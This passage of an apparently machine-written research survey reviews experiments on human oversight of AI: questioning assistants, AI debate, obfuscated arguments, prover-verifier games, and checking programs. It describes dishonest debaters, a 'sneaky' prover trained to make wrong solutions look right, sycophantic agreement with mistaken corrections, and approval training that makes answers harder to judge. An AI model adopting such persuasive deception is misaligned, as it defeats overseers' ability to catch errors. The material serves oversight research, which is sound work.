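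Participants could have answered the MMLU questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. If people either know an answer or guess, the unaided participants knew about 43% of the answers. The model's direct answers were right 57.2% of the time, so copying them for the other 57% of questions would give a rough score of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. This is almost exactly what participants scored with the assistant. Copying the answers from the model's best method would give them 80%.

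The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't. Both assumptions are optimistic, so real participants who followed this strategy would probably score lower. Still, the calculation shows that a team can outscore its model by 10 points or more without any skill at cross-examination.

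The same calculation for QuALITY gives between 72% and 77%, but it makes less sense there because a participant would have to spend her five minutes searching the story herself and still have time to consult the assistant. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation doesn't account for the QuALITY result, where people may have contributed other skills.

How people reached their answers matters for supervising better models. Selective deference works because people know some things that the model doesn't. As models learn more, people will have less knowledge to add, but the ability to spot bad arguments might stay useful for longer.

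### Why longer conversations ended in more wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues counted the messages participants sent in the original experiment and in a replication by the same team. The odds ratio in the last column is the factor by which the odds of a right answer changed with each extra message.

| Data | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer | Odds ratio per extra message |
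|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.87 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 0.93 compounds with each extra message. For a participant with a 75% chance of being right, one extra message is associated with a chance of about 74%, and ten extra messages with 59%. On MMLU, people who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right, even though they recommended resetting as a tactic.

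The original MMLU figures come from 399 answers that just four people gave to the same 100 questions. The statistical tests treat these answers as independent, so they overstate how certain the link is. The replication makes it unlikely that the link is due to chance.

Participants chose how long to talk, and hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, as in the invented study of easy and hard questions. So the result doesn't show that asking more questions made people less accurate.

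The difficulty of the questions explains the length of the conversations better than selective deference does. Selective deference would also produce short conversations when people already knew the answer, but deferring is quick, so conversations on unfamiliar questions would be short too. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports that in pilot tests, college mathematics was too hard for most people, who tended to accept the AI's first answer without much discussion. Bowman and colleagues' participants instead sent nearly six messages before a typical wrong answer. They may have deferred in the end, but apparently only after trying to settle the question some other way. Selective deference may therefore still explain much of the final score.

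Long conversations could also do some harm. Participants noticed that the assistant readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, so someone with a wrong idea might persuade the assistant to agree and then take its agreement as confirmation.

Comparing the four people's conversations about the same question could separate these explanations. If the person who sent the most messages was still the most likely to be wrong, the difficulty of the question couldn't be the whole reason. A better experiment would randomly limit some people to two messages and allow others ten.

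### Seven minutes on unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues designed the first of their two studies to make prior knowledge less useful. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Participants talked to GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and could not use the internet. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

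Participants received instructions on the tactics from the 2022 experiment, including definitions, true-or-false questions and resets. They were also told they could spend more than ten minutes on a question, and a comprehension check tested whether they understood this. They still spent only about seven minutes per question.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. They couldn't have gained much by choosing when to defer to the model. By the same guessing formula, they knew only about 10% of the answers, so answering those themselves and copying the model on the rest would have given them 77.5% at best.

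The conversation multiplied the odds that people gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. So people were picking up some sign of the model's errors rather than simply copying it, but when it was wrong, they still moved towards the wrong answer on average.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model had been right, so they rejected about 18% of its right answers. Because the model's right answers were three times as common as its wrong ones, participants would have had to correct 54% of the wrong ones just to match its accuracy.

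Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out what had gone well:

- In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions to reach the answer, or both.
- In 20, the model supported the right answer this time, despite having got the question wrong before.
- In the other 12, questioning the model had little to do with it. For instance, some participants learned nothing useful, and some seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

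Skilful questioning overturned a wrong answer in about one case in five (40 of 192). This depended on the model contradicting itself, and a model might not do that if it had a consistent false belief or was deceiving people competently.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, read two short arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each option. This made them less inclined to follow the model. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

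The benefit on the model's wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating. It makes sense, though, because an argument for the other option gives a non-expert a reason for doubt that she might never have thought to ask about. She may gain more from reading that argument than from spending the same few minutes on her own questions.

The study doesn't show how people would have done with fifteen minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues list the short time as a limitation, although people in their second study did no better than the AI after 20 minutes of online research.

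One result suggests that longer conversations may improve the model's reasoning rather than the human's judgment. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best result, 84.9%, up from 75%, came from imitating someone who had held particularly long conversations. They think the length helped by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer. However, this was the best of 192 attempts, so part of the gain may be luck.

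### What happens with better assistants

Chang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 650 online workers in the main study. They randomly assigned people to discuss questions from five MMLU subjects with either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker one. The table shows the results for people who first tried each question alone. For the "AI alone" scores, the model received the full question and answered in its own words.

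| Subject | People alone | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone | With Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 90% | 99% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 73% | 85% | 45% | 64% | 64% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 46% | 73% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 78% | 72% | 79% | 74% | 49% |

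People with GPT-4o did far better in mathematics and physics than people alone, but 9 to 21 points worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama roughly matched or beat Llama alone. Averaged over the subjects, GPT-4o alone scored about 25 points higher than Llama alone, but people with GPT-4o scored only about 5 points higher than people with Llama. A better assistant therefore helps, but most of its advantage can be lost in conversation with the user. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so on questions like these people can improve even less on the model's score and can fall further below it.

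After talking to the AI, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The laypeople who searched the internet about a medical case corrected about 20% of their wrong answers and changed about 11% of their right answers to wrong ones. The questions were very different, but the chatbots seem to have helped people correct wrong answers much more often without making them abandon right answers more often.

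Most corrections probably came from people adopting the AI's answer. In a pilot, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of the new answers matched the AI's. But only 34% of conversations in the main study were plain copying, where someone typed in nearly the exact question and submitted the AI's answer. That share might be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers had disabled copy and paste.

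Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations where the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed. One more message with the full question might have produced the right answer in many of these conversations.

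Extra messages helped less reliably in the medical conversations that Bean and colleagues studied, where people could talk to the chatbot for as long as they wanted. Some users steered the chatbot away from a mistake, but in two of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the chatbot made correct suggestions at first, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the patient and talk to the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for human users. The simulated patients may have drawn on medical knowledge they were told not to have, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But it suggests that the same chatbots can be much more useful to someone who knows what to tell them and which suggestions to accept.

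People also defer on questions that they could work out for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that mostly require careful thought. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and the solver has to say what place the runner is now in. (The answer is second.) Some participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it more than half the time.

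In the first of three experiments, people's accuracy was 25 points higher with the assistant than without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If people relied on an assistant equally whatever its accuracy, one that was right more than 38% of the time would raise their average score, even though they would do worse on the questions where they needed to catch its errors. Using the assistant also raised people's confidence, even after it had made mistakes.

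One of the other two experiments added time pressure, and the other added payment and feedback for each answer. The AI's wrong answers still lowered accuracy in both. But according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, people who received payment and immediate feedback were far more likely to override the AI's mistakes. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it's unclear how much feedback helped by itself. If it helped a lot, Bowman and colleagues' participants had an important advantage, because they saw the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues planned to remove that advantage in later work by letting people practise on a different task first.

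## Longer debates and the decision to stop

Someone who questions an AI assistant has to think of every challenge herself, but in a debate a second AI model raises challenges for her. The debaters search the material, and the judge rules on the point where they still disagree. In a debate over the San Jose lease, one side could cite the California statute of 1872 against the receipt rule, and the judge would need to read only that statute, not spend a week on contract law.

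### How a debate can save the judge's time

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through such debates. Training rewards the debater that a person thinks gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one debater gives up because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

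The debaters follow a single line of argument and leave out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. Skilled opponents should pick the line that decides the question. A debate about counting shows most clearly how much time this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and her two figures must add up to seven. She says four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob picks the second half, and Alice has to split it the same way. They continue like this, and after four splits in total she is claiming that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check that last claim, which is false because 9 is 3 times 3.

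Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute about the first billion numbers takes about 30 splits. The judge does some addition at each split and tests one number at the end. Testing all billion numbers herself, at one per second, would take more than 30 years.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They treat the judge as a program that can do only a modest amount of work. By itself, it can answer fairly easy questions. If one AI model gives it an answer with evidence, it can also answer questions that are hard to solve but easy to check. With two perfect debaters, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They call this an analogy because no real model can do unlimited computation.

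They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image-recognition program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Without the debate, it identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels. When two debating programs chose the pixels, it identified 88.9% from six and 85.2% from four.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate a judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes down every step of a long computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If there are a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits (binary digits) to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. Any question that an efficient debate can settle needs similarly little reading, which they put at about 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

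But the number of bits is a poor guide to how many minutes a judge needs. A judge can read a disputed sentence about surgery in seconds and still need an hour to decide whether it is true. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step is wrong.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a 2019 OpenAI project that looked for ways to let non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts. In later experiments, people debated physics questions. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

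Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. An honest debater can prove with a standard test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that no prime factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a real judge, because the two arguments look so different. But for the physics questions, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

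Giving the judge more time does little to solve this. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and each takes a minute to check. If she checks steps at random, she has a 6% chance of finding the error in an hour and a 48% chance in eight hours. In the earlier arithmetic, each step she checks is a hint with an *m* close to zero, because nearly every step is correct whether or not the argument is sound. To be certain, she has to check every step, so the debate saves her no work.

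Honest arguments can also be long, and small doubts about each step add up. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, she should be only 37% sure that all of them are right. In the honest physics arguments, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to expect.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in debates about short stories. Their debaters could quote the text as evidence and answer the judge's questions, which the physics experiments didn't allow.

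### Rules that limit how much the judge must check

One way to address the problem is to reduce the work an honest debater has to do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates that the honest side can always win with a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more. The drawback is that debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check.

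Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can find, Bob can win by giving her claims low probabilities, because she won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

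Bob could use the same tactic against some honest arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, he can give each one a probability of 99%, and Alice may be unable to prove that any of them is more likely than that. The method therefore only accepts arguments that still hold when the probabilities change slightly. A programmer could meet this condition with many overlapping tests, so that a reviewer can doubt any one test and still trust the program. When a correct answer has no such argument, the method rejects it. A revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem with a new definition of stability.

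That guarantee holds on average over many questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee that holds for each question, and calculate how many human judgments it requires. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support her claim, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has about a one in four chance of finding an error, and checking ten has about a 95% chance.

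If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, she loses her majority if even one of those 50 is false, so Bob might have to check them all. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if Bob points out that her argument is this fragile.

It may also be hard to judge whether a paper is correct, so the debate can continue over the claims inside it. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim after three levels. The debaters would have to repeat the debate some multiple of 64 times, with one human judgment at the end of each. That is far fewer judgments than the nearly one million claims in the full argument. But with six levels the 64 becomes 4,096, and that many judgments would take almost 700 hours at ten minutes each. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgments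 purely as answers to look up. The figure of about 20 bits is much lower because it assumes that Bob already knows where to look.

### Judges who chose when to stop

Michael and colleagues let judges end a debate whenever they liked. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 from its debate team, as debaters and judges. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. The judge then gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice as much space, so the judge could see the same amount of text per round.

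| | Sessions | Average rounds | Accuracy | Bits gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 |

Judges began close to 50%, since they hadn't read the story, and Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible score was about 92.5%. Human debate closed about 80% of that gap and human consultancy about 56%. The 10-point difference in judges' scores is only just statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

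On average, the debates revealed 3.5% of the story, or around 175 words, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Hurried readers of these stories could read about 175 words in 45 seconds, but these judges had debaters to find the relevant lines for them.

Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of wrong decisions. In 25% of the debates where the judge was wrong, she had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, she had changed her mind in the last round and stopped before anyone could respond to her new reasoning. These percentages are based on only about 25 wrong decisions. Judges who stopped after one round were less accurate than the others only if fewer than 25% of all debates ended that early.

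A simple remedy is to require another round after the first one and after any change of mind. Barnes and Christiano's rules instead let either debater continue by giving up a small part of its score, and the debate ends if neither is willing to. This leaves the decision to the people or models who know what they still have to say, whereas a judge has to guess whether the next reply will matter.

### When another round is worth its cost

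The judges in the story experiment paid for extra rounds with points. Their score was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% without hearing any arguments scores log₂(0.5), or −1. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3.

A calibrated judge who is 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 × log₂(0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25) = −0.81, before any penalty for extra rounds. At 80%, her expected score is −0.72. If an extra round carries a penalty of 0.05 points, it is worthwhile if it takes her from 75% to 80%, a gain of about 0.09, but not if it takes her from 90% to 91%, a gain of about 0.03.

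| Confidence now | Expected score | Confidence she must reach for one more round to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 63% |
| 60% | −0.97 | 66% |
| 75% | −0.81 | 78% |
| 90% | −0.47 | 91.5% |
| 95% | −0.29 | 96% |

A judge who knows nothing needs the largest improvement. Going from 50% to 60% gains only 0.03 points, so if she thinks just one round ahead, she will stop. But if a second round would take her to 70%, the two rounds together gain 0.12 points, more than the 0.10 deducted for them. She needs to consider several rounds at once, or she may give up on a debate that was slowly helping her.

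A calibrated judge can expect another round to raise her accuracy from 75% to 80% only if it might change her mind. If she expected to be 80% sure of answer A afterwards, she should be 80% sure already. For example, the round might leave her 80% sure of A eleven times out of twelve, and 80% sure of B the other time. An improvement from 90% to 91% could come from a round that reverses her choice once in 82 times. A round with no chance of changing her answer can't make her more accurate, although it can improve her score by showing her how confident to be.

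Real judges were sometimes overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who thinks she has a 5% chance of being wrong will see little reason to continue, even if the chance is really 12%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges also stopped early because another round took time and effort that the formula didn't count. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score and used the scores only to rank them.

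The last column of the earlier table shows how much judges gained per round, on the same scale as the 0.05-point penalty for each round. Judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round of human debate, which is more than the penalty, but only 0.00 to 0.01 bits per round in the other three conditions. After penalties, judges in those three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at once.

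The judges still learned something, since they were right at least 74% of the time. The score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A judge who is right on 74% of questions and always reports 74% confidence averages −0.83, while one who is right just as often but always reports 95% averages −1.18. Overconfidence therefore explains some of the poor results from consultancy.

The 0.09 is also an average over all the rounds in a debate. If the opening statements provided most of the information, the third round may not have been worth the time it took. A judge deciding whether to continue needs to know the value of the next round, which can't be determined from an average over past rounds.

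### Debates with a fixed number of rounds

Two other experiments gave every judge three rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 21 people judged arguments by language models about QuALITY stories the judges hadn't read. The judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Debate closed 97% of the gap between judges with no help and people who have read the story if those readers would score 89%, and 70% of it if they would score 100%. The researchers expected readers to score above 89%, because they had kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

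The project's judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each if all of those hours went on judging. Transcripts were limited to 900 words, which take less than four minutes to read, so the judges seem to have had time to think. The experiment varied whether judges could question the debaters between rounds, but not how much time they had. Judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate.

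More judging time might not have helped much, given why judges made wrong decisions. In 67% of the debates where the judge was wrong, the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations, and in 25% the judge had missed or misread something. Judges could correct their own mistakes by rereading, but the debater would need another round to add a better quotation, if they found one. Seven of the 16 judges who answered a survey said that more than three rounds would be useful.

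The researchers tested longer debates only with AI judges. Debate accuracy didn't improve with up to six rounds, and the weakest judge became clearly less accurate after the second round. But consultancy accuracy rose with more rounds, possibly because further questions made the AI judge less inclined to agree with the adviser.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 American participants judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half the participants already held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the debaters or the consultant, with access to relevant scientific sources. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

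Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Session counts reported by Rahman and colleagues show that the consultant still changed people's minds a great deal. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when it argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the consultant was on the wrong side about half the time.

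Debate's advantage in this experiment depends on how unreliable the consultant is. Real advisers are often right more than half the time. If the consultant had been right on 75% of the claims and people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have scored about 72%, slightly more than with debate. They could have scored 75% by always agreeing with it.

### The opponent and the extra rounds

In all three experiments, people were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (84% compared with 74%, 88% with 78%, and 70% with 60%). Extra rounds can't explain this, because two of the experiments gave both groups three rounds, and in the third, debate judges used fewer rounds than consultancy judges. The likely reason is that debate includes an opponent, who can present the evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges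 failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong.

The effect of adding a round to a debate is much less clear, because none of the three experiments randomly varied the number of rounds for human judges. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debates of one or two rounds, but their judges could also look at the story. Where judges chose the number of rounds themselves, harder questions probably led to longer debates, as with the chatbot conversations.

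The option of another round may also affect a debate when nobody uses it. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters had a reason not to lie because the judge could always ask for another round, in which the opponent could expose the lie. In a debate with a known last round, a debater can save a false claim for the end. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell all debaters that the debate might continue, then end it at random after one, two, four or eight rounds. The differences in accuracy would show how much the extra rounds helped, and a comparison with debates of announced length would show how much the option of another round helped.

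## Time to check worked solutions and programs

Someone checking a calculation or a computer program can read every line, unlike a judge in a debate over a story, who sees only the lines the debaters quote. If the checker still can't tell whether the work is right, she has either run out of time or reached a line she lacks the skill to follow.

### Lines a checker can test and lines she has to trust

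*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) includes a solution that a language model wrote to be wrong but look right. Two flatmates are painting rooms with areas of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. The model adds the areas to get 1,150, divides by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each person $100. But 1,150 divided by 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75. A checker can find this mistake even if she couldn't have planned the solution, because she only has to test one line at a time.

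If the problem hadn't given the coverage, and the solution simply stated that a gallon covers 400 square feet, she couldn't tell whether that was true by rereading the line. She could look up the coverage for paint, but in a medical calculation the equivalent figure might be a dose limit that applies only to patients with healthy kidneys, and she might not realise that it needs checking.

If errors are spread evenly over the lines and she catches every error in a line she tests, then

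share of wrong solutions caught = share of errors in lines she can follow × share of those lines she has time to test

Suppose a non-expert has time to check half of the lines she can follow. If 90% of the errors are in lines she can follow, she catches 45% of the wrong solutions, and doubling her time raises this to 90%. If only 30% of the errors are in lines she can follow, doubling her time raises the share she catches from 15% to 30%. As AI models get better at routine steps, more of their remaining errors will probably be in specialised steps, and extra time will then help her less.

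AI reviewers have a similar weakness. In small tests, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gave them short programs with one planted bug each. The AI model Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One program used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five reviews, Claude raised a possible problem with the order of the data instead and passed the program.

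### Checking compared with solving

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared solving questions with checking answers. The 32 participants were graduates in China, most of them experienced data labellers, and had up to 20 minutes per question. Some answered a multiple-choice question from scratch. Others judged two people's worked answers to it before giving their own.

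| Questions | Solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 66.3% in 14.6 min | 82.5% in 14.6 min |
| Civil service reasoning test | 69.7% in 16.3 min | 84.4% in 15.5 min |
| Visual patterns | 65.0% in 16.7 min | 75.0% in 16.0 min |
| English reading | 49.1% in 18.4 min | 58.1% in 17.0 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% in 17.8 min | 78.7% in 13.9 min |

Checkers were 7 to 16 points more accurate than solvers and took no longer. They did more than copy the solvers' answers. In mathematics, taking the answer two solvers agreed on, and picking one at random when they disagreed, would have scored only 66.4%. However, each checked answer used the work of three people, the checker and two solvers. In mathematics, checking did about as well as a vote among five people who solved the questions separately, which scored 81.8%.

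The same participants also checked solutions by the language model Qwen2.5-72B to questions that were too hard for most of them. On harder mathematics, they scored 43.8% alone in 23 minutes and 68.8% with the model's solutions in 25 minutes, while the model alone scored 63.3%. On an English test for language students, they scored 34.4% alone and 67.2% with the model's solutions, one question in 64 more than the model's 65.6%. When they checked solutions from a weaker version of the model, they beat that version by 7 points on both tests, so they added less when the model was better.

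### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A correct solution can still be hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems by rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then tried a training game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the "verifier", which scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has three steps:

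1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, using the known answers.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for convincing but incorrect solutions.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the training material and train a new verifier from scratch.

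Over the rounds, the verifier should become harder to fool. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a much weaker model can verify, and the hope is that people can verify them too.

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Half of the solutions were correct. The contractors couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

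Before this training, the contractors could reliably tell the model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Training the model for correctness alone made them noticeably slower and less accurate. With the checkability game, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover solved far more problems.

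Reading time may explain part of the decline after training for correctness alone. A sample task in the contractors' instructions is roughly 250 words long, including the question, and takes about a minute to read. According to the instructions, contractors might not have time to read everything. A longer solution therefore put them at a disadvantage even if every line was clear. Giving some contractors five minutes would have shown how much of the decline came from length rather than unclear reasoning.

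An earlier pilot gave ten people one minute per solution. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. The pilot also used different people and solutions, so we can't isolate the effect of the extra 15 seconds.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained in the prover-verifier game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. To reduce this loss, Kim and Lee split the job between two models. A "solver" learns to get the right answer, and a "translator" rewrites its solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. In training, the translator loses reward if it makes one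 of the solver's wrong answers look convincing.

With the small models Kim and Lee used, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9% right. A version of the original game got 22.3%, though they note that it may have done worse because the prover could not reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee left tests with human checkers to future work.

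Training a model to win human approval can also make its answers harder to judge. Wen and colleagues found this with programs as well as with answers about stories. Evaluators had up to ten minutes per program, and they made more errors after the model was trained this way, even though they spent slightly longer on each program. The researchers did not test longer limits.

### The same solution in a different layout

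Changing only the layout of a solution can help people check it better. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 people to one of four layouts for solutions to school mathematics problems. People who read plain text scored 73.5% and took 64.7 seconds per solution. Those who saw the steps as a diagram they could click through scored 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. Nine tenths of the solutions in the collection contained a planted error, so the experiment mainly tested how well people find mistakes and was a much weaker test of how often they reject good solutions.

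Programs take much longer to check. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 11 expert programmers and 19 non-experts tried to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. The non-experts could program but could rarely solve the hardest problems on a popular practice site. Working alone, the experts repaired 56.7% of the programs and spent at least 68 minutes, while the non-experts repaired 30% and spent at least 74 minutes.

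The researchers then had a language model split each program into smaller parts with a description of what each part should do. They plotted the program's quality against the minutes people had spent on it, and scored the split by the area under the curve. A split scored well if it helped people produce a better program or finish it sooner. The model learned from examples of good and bad splits to make better ones.

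With the programs split up, experts repaired 90% and non-experts 63.3%, which is more than the experts had repaired with whole programs. Non-experts needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass an average of 68% of their test cases. But both groups improved by 33.3 points, so the gap stayed at 26.7 points. The split saved everyone work but didn't replace the skills that the non-experts lacked. Most of the benefit came on hard problems. People did no better than chance at predicting which of two splits would be more helpful, so a checker may not know which kind of help to ask for.

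Splitting up a task helps only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some parts of a research question will still require difficult judgments, such as how much weight to give a particular experiment. Experts may disagree about these judgments, and a non-expert would have no obvious way to settle them, even with a week.

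### Non-coders with AI debaters

Researchers at New York University tested a larger skill gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge programs. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with the same five non-coders. They saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and chose the output they thought the program would produce. They could question two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and they had a search engine. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, covering four programs.

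One program started with the numbers 8 and 3. It wrote down the remainder after dividing 8 by 3, subtracted 3 from 8, and repeated this with the result until the number was no longer positive. The possible answers were 22 and 222. The remainders of 8, 5 and 2 are all 2, so the correct answer was 222. The program closely resembles a standard one for writing numbers in base 3, in which 8 is 22. A programmer who recognised the standard version could overlook the subtraction and choose 22. A patient beginner who knew what the symbols meant could work out the correct answer in a minute or two.

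| | Pilot 1, easier programs | Pilot 2, harder programs |
|---|---|---|
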